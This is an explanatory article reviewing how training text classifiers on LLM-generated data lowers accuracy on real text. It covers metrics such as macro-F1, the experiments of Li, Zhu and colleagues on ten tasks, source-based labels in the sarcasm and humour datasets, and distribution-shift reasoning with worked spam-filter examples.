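# How Training on LLM-Generated Data Degrades Text Classifiers, and What Controls Help

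## What does training a classifier on LLM-generated data involve?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. News sites use classifiers to file articles by topic, online platforms use them to find abusive posts, and phone and email companies use them to filter spam. Classifiers learn from examples already labeled with the correct category. For a long time, people supplied nearly all of those examples. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text, to write or label examples in response to prompts. Classifiers trained this way often do worse on real text than classifiers trained on real examples. The size of the gap depends on the task and on how the LLM produced the data.

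### A spam filter, from data to test

A spam filter for text messages can be trained, for example, on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SMS Spam Collection* (2012), which contains 5,574 messages, 747 of them spam and 4,827 legitimate. One of the spam messages offers a Sony DVD recorder to anyone who can name the capital of Australia. A typical legitimate one reads "Ok lar... Joking wif u oni...". Each message has a gold label, the category that counts as correct. Gold labels usually come from human annotators or from the source of the text. The source matters a lot in this collection, because 425 of the spam messages come from a British forum where phone users complain about spam, while 3,375 of the legitimate ones come from a corpus gathered in Singapore, mostly from students.

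To build a filter, researchers first divide the messages. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023), Li, Zhu and colleagues put 70% of this collection into a training set, 5% into a validation set for monitoring the training, and 25% into a held-out test set. The filter learns only from the training set, so its performance on the test set is the best available estimate of how it will do on new messages.

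The filter is usually a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The most common encoders in this literature are BERT and RoBERTa, which have already learned a lot about language from general text. Fine-tuning adds a small output layer that converts the numbers into a probability for each category, then adjusts the network on the labelled examples so that the gold label becomes more probable. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use them. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026), for example, uses RoBERTa as its main encoder.

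People train a small model, rather than have an LLM label each message "spam" or "not spam", mostly because the small model is cheaper to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard English datasets. The encoders were competitive in quality and often better, at one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and delay. However, they had learned from between 25,000 and 560,000 real labelled examples, which people who turn to generated data don't have.

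Small models are easier to justify on cost than on accuracy. In *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 classified 95.8% of movie-review sentences correctly when used directly, compared with 93.5% for a BERT model trained on more than 67,000 human-labelled sentences. But using GPT-3 on the 1,821 test sentences cost $7.33. At that price, a filter processing a million messages a day would cost about $4,000 a day. LLM prices have changed a great deal since 2022, but a model that runs cheaply on one's own machines is still appealing.

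### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly. Precision and recall are calculated for one class at a time. Precision for spam is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and recall for spam is the share of actual spam that the filter flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low unless both are reasonably high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

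The difference shows up as soon as one class is rare. Take 100 test messages in roughly the proportions of the SMS collection, 13 spam and 87 legitimate, and three imaginary filters:

| Filter | Spam caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1, spam | F1, legitimate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 of 13 | 1 | 98% | 92.3% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| Timid | 5 of 13 | 0 | 92% | 55.6% | 95.6% | 75.6% |
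| Flags nothing | 0 of 13 | 0 | 87% | 0% | 93.0% | 46.5% |

The timid filter lets most spam through, yet its accuracy is only six points lower than the good filter's, while its macro-F1 is 20 points lower. A filter that flags nothing reaches 87% accuracy. On the full SMS collection, it would get 86.6% accuracy and 46.4% macro-F1, if its spam precision, which is zero divided by zero, is counted as zero by convention. According to Google's course material on classification, a model that never predicts a class making up 1% of the data has 99% accuracy.

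A spam filter trained on LLM-generated text may flag too few messages. If the LLM writes only the most obvious kind of spam, the filter will catch obvious spam and miss the rest, and its accuracy will barely change.

In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found that two different formulas are called macro-F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table. The other averages precision and recall across classes first and then combines the averages, which would raise the timid filter's score from 75.6% to 80.4%. The two results can differ by as much as 50 points, and the choice of formula can change which of two classifiers scores higher. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) shows that this score still depends on the proportions of the classes in the test set, so macro-F1 scores from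 test sets with different proportions are not directly comparable.

Macro-F1 can also hide failures on rare cases within a class. If one in fifty spam messages is an unusual kind of fraud, a filter can miss every such fraud with little effect on its score.

### Three ways an LLM enters the pipeline

An LLM can write the training texts if the user names a label and asks for a text that fits it. For the spam task, Li, Zhu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to play a person planning to send a spam message, told it that scammers imitate everyday conversation, and asked for creative and unique messages. A parallel prompt asked for ordinary messages, including some that look like spam. They generated 3,000 texts for each label. Prompting with no real examples is called zero-shot generation. In their few-shot version, they showed the model a few randomly chosen real messages before each request and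 told it not to simply rewrite them.

A user can give the LLM a label and ask for a matching text, or have it write a text first and name the category afterwards. Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, recommend fixing the label first, because this prevents the model from inventing categories and lets the user control class proportions. That control is useful for a spam filter, where real spam is scarce and an LLM can generate as much as the user wants. However, Li and colleagues also note that text generated this way may contain hints about the label.

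Alternatively, the LLM supplies only the labels, marking each message in an existing unsorted collection as spam or legitimate. The texts are then real, odd spellings included, and any errors are in the labels. This was an early use of GPT-3. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, a 2021 paper on the method, also considered having people correct the labels the model was least confident about. The approach gets awkward when there are many categories, because the prompt has to explain all of them, as Ding and colleagues found with a task that had 64.

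The remaining option is to add generated examples to a real dataset. Li, Bonatti and colleagues combined 100 real examples with 1,000 from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The additions may be new texts or paraphrases of existing ones, and they may go only to classes that are short of data. For example, an operator with thousands of ordinary messages and forty spam messages could generate only more spam. In few-shot generation, by contrast, real messages guide the LLM but the classifier need not train on them, and it did not in the main experiments of Li, Zhu and colleagues.

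### Why people do it

The most obvious reason to train a classifier on LLM-generated data is cost. Ding and colleagues estimated that people would charge $221 to $300 to label 3,000 movie-review sentences and would need about 1,000 minutes. GPT-3 labelled the same number for $11.31 in 14 minutes, and wrote 3,000 labelled sentences of its own for $0.91 in 4 minutes. The classifier trained on the sentences GPT-3 wrote was the weakest of the three.

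Often, though, money would not quickly solve the problem, because the examples do not exist yet. Xue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoGeTS*, use an LLM to generate text because collecting enough for every class in a working system is difficult and slow. The same shortage affects specialised fields and languages with little labelled text. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) studies patents, where some categories have far fewer documents than others. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, generated training data in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Azerbaijani.

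Privacy is another motive for using LLM-generated data, which *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) lists alongside limited resources. For example, few people want strangers reading their text messages. The privacy argument is strongest for zero-shot generation. Few-shot generation puts some real messages into the prompt, and labelling existing messages puts all of them there, so if the LLM runs on another company's servers, that company receives the private text. Some of the controls that improve generated data therefore weaken its privacy advantage.

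### What makes generation uncontrolled

In uncontrolled generation, the user gives the LLM no real examples, sets no conditions to make the texts vary, does not check whether each text fits its label, and has no real test set for evaluating the trained classifier. For example, a user might ask an LLM for 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 ordinary ones, train a filter on them, and put it into use without any of these controls.

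Leaving out real examples, diversity conditions or label checks can damage the classifier, and without a real test set the operator won't see the damage. If the operator tests the filter on a held-out tenth of the generated messages, it will probably score very well because those messages share the patterns of the training messages. That score is little evidence of how the filter handles real messages such as "Joking wif u oni".

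Published experiments rarely go to that extreme. They nearly always test on real text, because otherwise they couldn't measure the loss, and most include some control. Lago and colleagues' simplest prompt, "Naive", gives only basic instructions and the average length of the real texts, and their next one adds two real examples. But they also removed near-duplicates from everything they generated. Across their tasks, which included grammatical tagging and parsing, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text to match the size of the human dataset. Even in their zero-shot setting, Li, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly asked for "something more diverse". Results for "zero-shot data" may well understate the loss from generating data without any controls, at least with the same generator.

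Pecher and colleagues used much tighter controls. They put ten real examples into the prompt, used the generator (Llama-3 70B) to classify each of its own texts as acceptable or not, and checked a subset by hand. Their results are evidence about a different practice from generating text with a bare prompt, although the output of both is called synthetic data.

### One round or many

Generated data can harm a classifier in a single round, without any model's output being fed back into it. An LLM produces a dataset, a classifier trains on it, and the classifier does worse on real messages than it would have if trained on real data. This can happen if the generated texts differ from real ones in any way that matters to the task. Language models can be affected too. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reports experiments in which including a fixed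 share of text from a small model, DistilGPT-2, kept a language model's validation loss persistently higher than training on real text alone.

Degradation over repeated rounds requires a feedback loop, in which one model's output becomes training data for the next. The operator might retrain the spam filter every month on messages that the previous version sorted, so that spam it missed in January enters February's training set labeled as legitimate. Or the texts might come from a generator that was trained on earlier generated texts. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) studies a general version of the problem, in which synthetic data is repeatedly added to a possibly small stock of natural data and the origin of any single example is uncertain. The best-known result of such loops is model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and of rare cases.

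The two problems require different evidence, and most measurements on text classification cover a single round. Ding and colleagues, both Li teams, and Pecher and colleagues all generated data, trained classifiers on it and tested them, without passing the classifiers' output to a new generation of models. Any losses they found arose without a loop, so an operator who generates training data only once can suffer them too.

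## How much accuracy is lost when generated text replaces real text?

Li, Zhu and colleagues ran ten experiments, including the one on spam, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. When the prompt included no real examples, training on generated text instead of real text lowered macro-F1 by an average of about 19 points, with losses ranging from 3 to 41 points across tasks.

### Ten tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo

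The tasks included sorting news articles by topic, naming the relation between two things in a Wikipedia sentence (such as a river and its tributary), telling positive movie reviews from negative ones, and spotting irony in tweets. For each task, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 3,000 texts per label with a zero-shot prompt and another 3,000 with a few-shot prompt. Li and colleagues then cut the larger of the real and generated training sets down to the size of the smaller one. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on each set, tested them all on real texts, repeated every experiment three times and reported the averages. BERT's macro-F1 scores, in percent, were:

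| Task | Real text | Zero-shot text | Few-shot text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relations | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Movie reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| SMS spam | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Reddit emotions | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Tweet irony | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Tweet emotions | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Financial sentiment | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
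| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Crowd workers judged the first four tasks the most objective. On these, training on zero-shot text lowered accuracy by an average of 5.5 points, a difference that Li and colleagues call "remarkably small". It may matter more to someone running a spam filter. BERT's accuracy on text messages fell from 98.8% to 95.1%, an increase from about 12 mistakes per thousand messages to 49. On news topics, mistakes more than doubled.

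The average loss on the other six tasks was 27.4 points. The sarcasm classifier's accuracy was 51.2% with only two possible labels, so it had learned almost nothing from the generated headlines that helped it classify real ones.

Putting real examples in the prompt cut BERT's average loss to 8.0 points. Each few-shot prompt held only a few examples, but Li and colleagues drew them from a pool of 10% of the original training data, which for humour would be 16,000 texts. BERT trained directly on this pool beat BERT trained on few-shot generated text on seven of the ten tasks, scoring 76.1% against 63.6% on sarcasm and 94.8% against 86.9% on humour. So on most tasks, the real texts were more useful as training data than as examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

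It also mattered that the examples in the prompts were real. When Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo's own zero-shot output as the examples, BERT trained on the resulting data scored below the ordinary zero-shot result on five of six tasks. On the sixth, movie reviews, its score rose from 81.2% to 86.9%, while its score on spam fell from 93.8% to 81.1%. The table may have those two new scores swapped, because switching them would put both below zero-shot, which would match Li and colleagues' description of the experiment.

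Irony is the only task where classifiers scored higher when trained on generated text than on real text, by 9.3 points with either encoder. Li and colleagues suggest that writing ironic tweets suits an LLM because it is a creative task with few formal constraints. But when the same LLM wrote the tweets without examples, BERT scored 8.8 points lower than with real text, so creativity can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the generated tweets were more clearly ironic, or more clearly not, than the real ones. Li and colleagues did not test either explanation.

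### A misprint, and some noise

RoBERTa's results are similar to BERT's, with an average zero-shot loss of 16.9 points. The reported average few-shot loss of 6.7 points needs a correction. On movie reviews, RoBERTa scored 89.0% with real text and 82.4% with few-shot text, a drop of 6.6 points, but both the preprint by Li and colleagues and the published conference version list the drop as 1.6. The 82.4% is probably right, because it appears again in an appendix, where the differences calculated from it are correct. The 6.7 average was calculated from the wrong figure. Using 6.6 instead, the average loss is about 7.2 points, and RoBERTa's average gain from real examples in the prompt falls from 10.3 points to 9.8. The correction doesn't change the general picture.

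Li and colleagues report averages over three runs but not how much the runs varied. Their appendices suggest the variation was sometimes large. BERT's zero-shot score on financial sentiment is 48.2% in the main table and 55.3% in a later one, for what seems to be the same setup. On spam, BERT scored 98.2% when trained on the pool of real examples and 97.2% when trained on the larger real set. Losses of 20 or 40 points are far too big to come from this kind of noise, but differences of two or three points between individual tasks may be noise.

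### Checks on the main result

Generating more zero-shot text did not make up for whatever was wrong with it, at least without filtering. Li and colleagues varied the amount from half to three times the size of the real training set. As the amount grew, spam scores barely changed, going from 92.9% to 91.8%, while sarcasm scores fell steadily from 56.2% to 43.7%. Scores on tweet emotions rose at first and then fell back.

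GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data might also have included the older datasets. If the model had memorised some of the real texts and reproduced them, the measured losses would be too small. Li and colleagues therefore added two newer collections, reviews of the ChatGPT app and tweets from 2022. Classifiers trained on zero-shot text scored 6.1 points lower on the reviews and 15.4 points lower on the tweets than those trained on real text. These losses are close to the earlier ones on similar tasks, so memorisation probably didn't distort the main results much.

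They also tried two other generators on six of the tasks: GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The choice of generator mattered on spam, where classifiers scored 86.4% when trained on text from GPT-2 Large, 88.5% with Llama 2 and 93.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It made little difference on humour, where the scores were 51.5%, 57.2% and 56.0% in the same order, all about 40 points or more below the score with real text. SunGen, a more elaborate generation pipeline, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's humour score only to 59.9%.

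A generator rarely improves this much without the humour score improving too. Humour may be too subtle for all three models, and Li and colleagues argue for a version of this explanation. But there is also a good deal of support for another explanation, that the humour test requires something no generator could have known from the prompt.

### Does subjectivity explain the losses?

Li and colleagues propose that generated text works less well the more subjective the task is. To rank the tasks, they recruited 54 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker saw ten pairs of tasks, with descriptions and examples, and chose the more objective task in each pair. This produced 540 judgements, or about 12 for each of the 45 possible pairs. For each pair, the researchers drew an arrow from the task that most workers judged more subjective to the other task,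 then looked for an order in which all the arrows pointed the same way. They treated tasks whose arrows formed a circle as equally subjective.

The last six tasks in the table tie because majorities among the workers contradicted each other, as they would if people found irony more subjective than humour, humour more subjective than sarcasm, and sarcasm more subjective than irony. The method couldn't put these tasks in order, so the tie doesn't show that they are equally subjective. Most of the variation in the losses is among these six, where the loss from zero-shot text ranged from 8.8 to 41.0 points, and the ranking can't explain any of the differences among them.

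I would not lean heavily on the rest of the ranking either.

 

Li and colleagues told the workers that an objective classification relies on "clear, identifiable features in the text (e.g., keywords or phrases)" and needs no personal interpretation. Such keywords make a task easy for an LLM to imitate and for a small classifier to learn, whether or not people disagree about the answers. A ranking based on this definition could therefore predict the accuracy losses even if disagreement did not contribute to them.

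The researchers also measured the subjectivity of single texts. They took 50 test texts per category, had at least three workers label each one, and calculated an agreement score:

agreement = workers who chose the most popular label / all workers who labelled the text

A headline that five of seven workers call sarcastic has an agreement of 0.71. Li and colleagues trained BERT on text generated zero-shot and measured its accuracy on test texts above an agreement threshold, which they raised step by step. On eight of the ten tasks, accuracy rose with the threshold, often with a rank correlation above 0.85.

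Those correlations look stronger than they are. A text with high agreement is also counted at every lower threshold, so neighbouring points share most of their data, which makes a smooth trend more likely. BERT classifiers trained on real text showed a similar but usually weaker trend, which suggests that the trend is partly due to texts people agree on simply being easier to classify. The two tasks without the trend, sarcasm and financial sentiment, had two of the three largest losses. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked the political and financial knowledge these tasks need, which may be right but is a different explanation from subjectivity.

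### Less varied text

Li and colleagues also compared how varied the texts were, using two scores based on the distances between them. The Remote Clique score is the average distance between all pairs of texts, while the Chamfer score is the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbor. For example, a set of a thousand spam messages might cover ten very different scams, with a hundred nearly identical messages for each. Its Remote Clique score would be fairly high because most pairs of messages describe different scams, but its Chamfer score would be close to zero because every message has a near copy.

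By these measures, real text was generally the most diverse and zero-shot text the least. The Chamfer score fell significantly more from real to zero-shot text on the six subjective tasks than on the other four. The classifiers also learned the generated sets faster and were more prone to overfitting, which means fitting the training texts at the expense of new ones. These results are consistent with GPT-3.5 Turbo reusing a few ways of expressing humor or sadness, whatever the reason.

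Few-shot generated text was significantly closer to the real examples than zero-shot text was on every task except movie reviews, which is also the only task where few-shot text didn't help BERT. This is suggestive, but it is a correlation across ten tasks that differ in many other ways. Showing that low diversity caused the losses would have required varying diversity while keeping the task and labels fixed.

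### Labels that follow the source

The sarcasm and humour results have a more specific problem because both datasets assign gold labels by the source of each text, without anyone judging the texts individually.

The sarcasm collection, described by Misra (2022) in *News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection*, labels headlines from The Onion, a satirical news site, as sarcastic and headlines from HuffPost as not sarcastic. Li and colleagues used a version with 26,709 headlines, the number given in *Sarcasm Detection using Hybrid Neural Network* (2019), an earlier paper by Misra and Prahal Arora. Misra considers the labels high quality because The Onion exists to publish sarcastic news. But Misra also suggests using the collection to train fake news detectors. The labels can serve both purposes because they record which outlet published each headline.

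The humour dataset has the same structure. In *ColBERT*, Annamoradnejad and Zoghi (2020) labelled 100,000 Reddit jokes as humorous and 100,000 HuffPost headlines as not humorous. To remove some of the superficial differences a classifier might exploit, they kept only texts of similar length and converted the headlines to sentence case. Even so, a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, reached 87.6% accuracy. It can't follow a joke to its punchline, but it can pick up that headlines and Reddit jokes use different words.

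A classifier trained on real text from these collections can therefore do well by learning HuffPost's style. Two studies of similar datasets suggest that classifiers do learn publishers' styles. *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (2018) reports 99.6% accuracy for a satire classifier tested on articles from publishers that also appeared in its training data. When the researchers held one satirical and one regular publisher out of training and tested on those, accuracy fell to 88.2% and F1 fell from about 97% to 76.3%. Labeling every article as regular news would have given 74.8% accuracy, so the classifier had learned something about satire, but a good part of its original score came from recognizing the publishers.

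*Dutch Humor Detection by Generating Negative Examples* (2020) reports that two kinds of neural network could tell Dutch jokes from news or proverbs about 94% of the time, but failed when an algorithm built the non-jokes with templates. According to the paper, the networks were probably relying on vocabulary, or on the short length of news and proverbs.

Neither experiment used the datasets in Li and colleagues' study, and there is some contrary evidence. Misra found no obvious difference between the two groups of headlines in length, sentiment or the most common kinds of words, so the cues may be subtler than in the Dutch case. But the prompts that Li and colleagues used make the source problem hard to dismiss.

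The humour prompt asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a short text that was or wasn't humorous, but didn't specify that every non-humorous text in the test set was a news headline. A generated sentence about doing the laundry could fit the non-humorous label and still teach the classifier little about HuffPost headlines. Adding real examples to the prompt showed that one class looked like headlines, and BERT's score rose by 30.9 points, the largest gain on any task. Sarcasm gained only 12.5 points. Its prompt already asked for headlines in both classes, so the examples added less information, and a publication's house style is harder to copy than the general form of a headline.

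GPT-3.5 Turbo also did badly when Li and colleagues had it classify the humour texts directly, scoring 59.2% compared with 97.0% for BERT trained on real text. This gap is easier to explain if BERT had learned where the texts came from, because it would be odd for a small encoder from 2018 to win by 38 points on a test that mainly measured an understanding of humour.

### What the workers' disagreement means

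People did not do well on these texts either. On sarcasm, the workers' mean agreement was 64%, with an average of 7.7 labels per headline. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because even random answers produce a majority. If eight people labeled a text by tossing coins, the larger group would contain 64% of them on average.

Krippendorff's α measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. Li and colleagues report values of 0.51 for news topics and 0.43 for relations, but 0.06 for humour, 0.03 for irony, 0.01 for sarcasm and −0.03 for financial sentiment.

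These figures show that people hardly agree on what is sarcastic or funny, which fits the subjectivity explanation, but that explanation doesn't account for BERT's high scores with real text. BERT matched the gold labels with 97.0% macro-F1 on humour and 89.9% on sarcasm. A model could do this by predicting the outlet, which is a fact about each text, but not by predicting a personal judgement that people make almost at random.

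The workers may also have been careless. Most people should be able to tell a Reddit joke from a headline about parenting, yet agreement on humour was barely above chance. Agreement on movie reviews was also low (α = 0.19), even though workers only had to say whether a review was positive or negative. Li and colleagues included attention checks, but they acknowledge that workers without linguistic training may have added variability. If carelessness explains much of the disagreement, then α is a poor measure of subjectivity and the agreement analysis is less convincing.

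Subjective tasks still show larger losses than objective ones when the two suspect datasets are left out. The four remaining subjective tasks each draw on a single kind of text, either Reddit comments, tweets or financial news. With zero-shot text, the loss was 21.1 points on these tasks and 5.5 on the objective ones. Subjectivity could explain the difference, but so could specialised knowledge or the number of ways people express an emotion. With few-shot text, the losses were 7.1 points on the subjective tasks and 3.9 on the objective ones, though the gain on irony lowers the first figure a lot.

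Labels that correlate with the text's source don't always lead to a large loss, either. The SMS collection also takes much of its spam and its ordinary messages from different places, yet the loss from zero-shot text was only 3.4 points. Spam has features that GPT-3.5 Turbo could generate without examples from the collection, such as prizes and urgent requests to call a number. Large losses occur when the real labels depend on something that the prompt leaves out.

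The losses of around 40 points on sarcasm and humour are therefore poor estimates of how much subjectivity reduces accuracy, because they also reflect the lack of information in the generated data about which websites the test examples came from. Measuring the two effects separately would require a test set in which people judged each headline individually, with headlines drawn from many outlets. On that test, a classifier trained on The Onion and HuffPost would probably lose some of its advantage, while accuracy might fall less for one trained on generated headlines.

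### A claim about classification in general

Later papers sometimes draw broader conclusions from the 2023 study by Li, Zhu and colleagues than it can support. In *NeSy is alive and well*, Abi Akl (2024) writes that Li et al. "highlighted the dangers of uncontrolled data generation", which harms performance "most notably on classification tasks". But Li et al. studied only classification, so their results can't show that it suffers more than other tasks, such as translation or summarisation. They also controlled generation to some extent by repeatedly asking for variety. Abi Akl leaves out that they saw "great potential" in generated data for highly objective tasks.

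Generated data can easily seem to help, as it did in Abi Akl's own experiment on classifying comments in C code as useful or not. Abi Akl gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 17 rules and had it write a script that produced 5,000 labelled examples. After Abi Akl added these to 11,873 existing examples, a neural network's score on useful comments rose from 88.5% to 91.4%.

But the cross-validation used the combined dataset, so the test data also included the script's examples. These were very easy to classify, because every useful comment followed a fixed pattern, such as "Declaration of Variable in the line of code", while the useless ones were mostly random characters. If the network classified all of these correctly and did no better than before on the rest, its score would still rise to 91% or 92%. The improvement is therefore no evidence that the network got better at classifying real comments.

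### Newer generators

Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo because OpenAI had not yet released an official API for GPT-4, and they warned that their conclusions might not hold for better models. Three years later, *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (September 2026), a paper on cyberbullying, still cites their work when describing the findings on generated and real training data as mixed.

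*Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025) studied cyberbullying detection, where real examples are especially hard to get because many of the people involved are children. The researchers compared BERT classifiers trained on data generated by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2, all from 2024, with classifiers trained on real, human-labelled data. They did at least 45 training runs and measured accuracy and macro-F1.

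The classifier trained on real data reached 81.5% accuracy, and BERT trained on generated data reached 75.8%. This 5.7-point gap is modest next to the losses on sarcasm and humour, but always answering "harmless" would have scored 69.7%. Real data improved on that baseline by 11.8 points and generated data by 6.1, about half as much. With data from GPT-4o, accuracy only about matched the baseline. That classifier may still have caught some bullying while also raising false alarms, but by accuracy alone the GPT-4o data was worth very little.

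Newer models did not remove the loss in this experiment, and the most famous of the three produced some of the weaker data. It is harder to say how much the loss has shrunk since 2023, because Kazemi and colleagues worked on a different task from any of the ten in the earlier study, with different generators and prompts. The models of late 2026 are also far stronger than GPT-4o. Rerunning the original ten tasks with one of them, using the same prompts and test sets, would measure the change directly for the emotion and finance tasks. Even with a much better model, the sarcasm and humour results would still depend on whether the generated text happened to resemble The Onion, Reddit and HuffPost, the sources of the test data.

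## Why does generated text mislead a classifier?

A classifier picks up whatever separates the categories in its training data. When generated examples differ from real ones, it can pick up patterns that don't hold for real text and miss patterns that do. To describe the differences precisely, let X be a text and Y its label. Real examples follow a distribution with two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

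Real examples follow P(Y) × P(X|Y), where P(Y) is how common each label is and P(X|Y) is how likely each text is among texts with that label. Generated examples follow Q(Y) × Q(X|Y) instead. A user who asks for 3,000 spam messages and 3,000 ordinary ones sets Q(Y) to one half for each label, while the LLM and the prompt determine Q(X|Y).

The class proportions, Q(Y), are easier to fix than the distribution of text within each class, Q(X|Y). Q(X|Y) can differ from P(X|Y) because the generated texts leave out rare kinds of text, nearly copy each other, or are too typical of their label. Their wording may also reveal the label, and some texts may not match their label at all. Together, these differences can make a large generated dataset less useful than a small real one. *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal* (Kuo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that training on more than 3,000 generated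 examples produced a worse classifier than training on 200 to 400 real ones, both for financial sentiment and for recognising paraphrases. The generated examples did help with irony in tweets.

### A worked example

Suppose real spam is 60% type A (fake prizes), 30% type B (fake delivery notices) and 10% type C (strangers posing as a friend who needs money). An LLM writes spam that is 95% type A, 5% type B and 0% type C. A filter trained on this spam catches 95% of type A, which it saw often, 70% of type B, which it saw rarely, and 30% of type C, which it never saw. All these numbers are assumptions.

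| Type | Share of real spam | Share of generated spam | Recall | Missed per 1,000 real spam messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 95% | 30 |
| B | 30% | 5% | 70% | 90 |
| C | 10% | 0% | 30% | 70 |

The filter's recall on each kind of test set is the average of these recalls, weighted by how common each type is there:

Real spam: 0.60 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% + 0.10 × 30% = 81%

Generated spam: 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%, or about 94%

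If a filter trained on real spam would catch 95% of every type, the generated data has lowered recall by 14 points. An operator who tests on generated spam sees a drop of about one point. Type B accounts for more missed messages than type C, even though the filter was trained on some examples of type B, because type B is three times as common.

An operator who knew the real proportions could correct part of this by multiplying the weight of each type B example by 6 (30% divided by 5%) and of each type A example by 0.63. Reweighting cannot help with type C, because there are no type C examples.

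Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove theorems about this distinction in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*. They assume that every generated example has the right label, so the only problem is which examples appear. If the ratio P(X)/Q(X) never exceeds some number K, the error rate on real data is at most K times the error rate on generated data, and more generated data eventually helps. If the generator never produces some kinds of real data, there is no such limit. A flexible enough model can then be almost perfect on generated data and almost as wrong as possible on the kinds that are missing, and no test that uses only generated data can detect this failure.

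If the classifier's output and the true labels both change only gradually between similar examples, the classifier is guaranteed to be right about real examples that are close enough to generated ones it classifies confidently and correctly. This is roughly why the imaginary filter still catches 30% of type C, since a message from a false friend may share a few features with a message about a fake prize.

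### What a generated test set can tell you

Odunlami and colleagues also tested a worst case, using images. Four recent image generators recreated photographs of big cats and bears, 32,200 images in all. They then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real photographs with wrong ones. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones.

This training setup would not arise by accident. When the researchers trained 90 different networks normally, on generated images alone, error on generated images predicted error on real ones quite well, with an r² of up to 0.92 within a single generator. A generated test set can therefore help in choosing between classifiers trained on the same data.

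A classifier's accuracy on generated images is a poor guide to how useful those images are as training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compares image classifiers trained on the output of 13 generators. The one trained on images from Qwen's generator scored 97.9% on generated images and 9.9% on real ones. With the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the scores were 79.6% and 45.5%. The classifier trained on Stable Diffusion XL Turbo images had the highest score on generated images, 99.2%, but scored only 10.3% on real ones, the second-worst result of the 13.

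These results are for images, and the sizes of the gaps may differ for text, but generated text tests also seem to be easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had LLMs write new versions of two reading comprehension tests. The new questions were often valid, but they were easier for LLMs than the questions people had written.

### Wrong proportions and wrong labels

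The effect of wrong class proportions follows from Bayes' rule. If the texts within each class are realistic and only the proportions are off, then

real odds of spam = classifier's odds × [P(spam) / P(ordinary)] ÷ [Q(spam) / Q(ordinary)]

Suppose a filter is trained on equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages, then used where 13% of messages are spam. If it gives a message a 70% chance of being spam, that is odds of 2.33. Adjusting for the actual share of spam gives odds of 2.33 × 13/87 = 0.35, or a 26% chance, so the filter flags a message that is probably fine. Raising the threshold for flagging from 50% to 87% would fix this.

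Wrong proportions of this kind make a filter flag legitimate messages, and types of spam missing from the generated data make it overlook spam. The two errors can partly cancel in the total number of flagged messages, so a filter might flag about 13% of messages and still flag many of the wrong ones.

Texts that don't match the requested label are harder to correct. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) measured how common these texts are in natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Proebsting and Poliak gave four LLMs from 2023 the instructions that crowd workers had received for SNLI, a well-known dataset, then checked 300 examples from each source by hand.

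They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for the human-written examples. Agreement was 89.7% for Llama 2 70B, 83.7% for Mistral 7B and 77.0% for PaLM 2, whose data they then dropped. For every LLM, agreement was lowest on entailment, where it fell to 62% for PaLM 2. Labeling errors concentrated in one class can teach a classifier the wrong boundary for that class. An LLM that only labels real texts can make similar mistakes.

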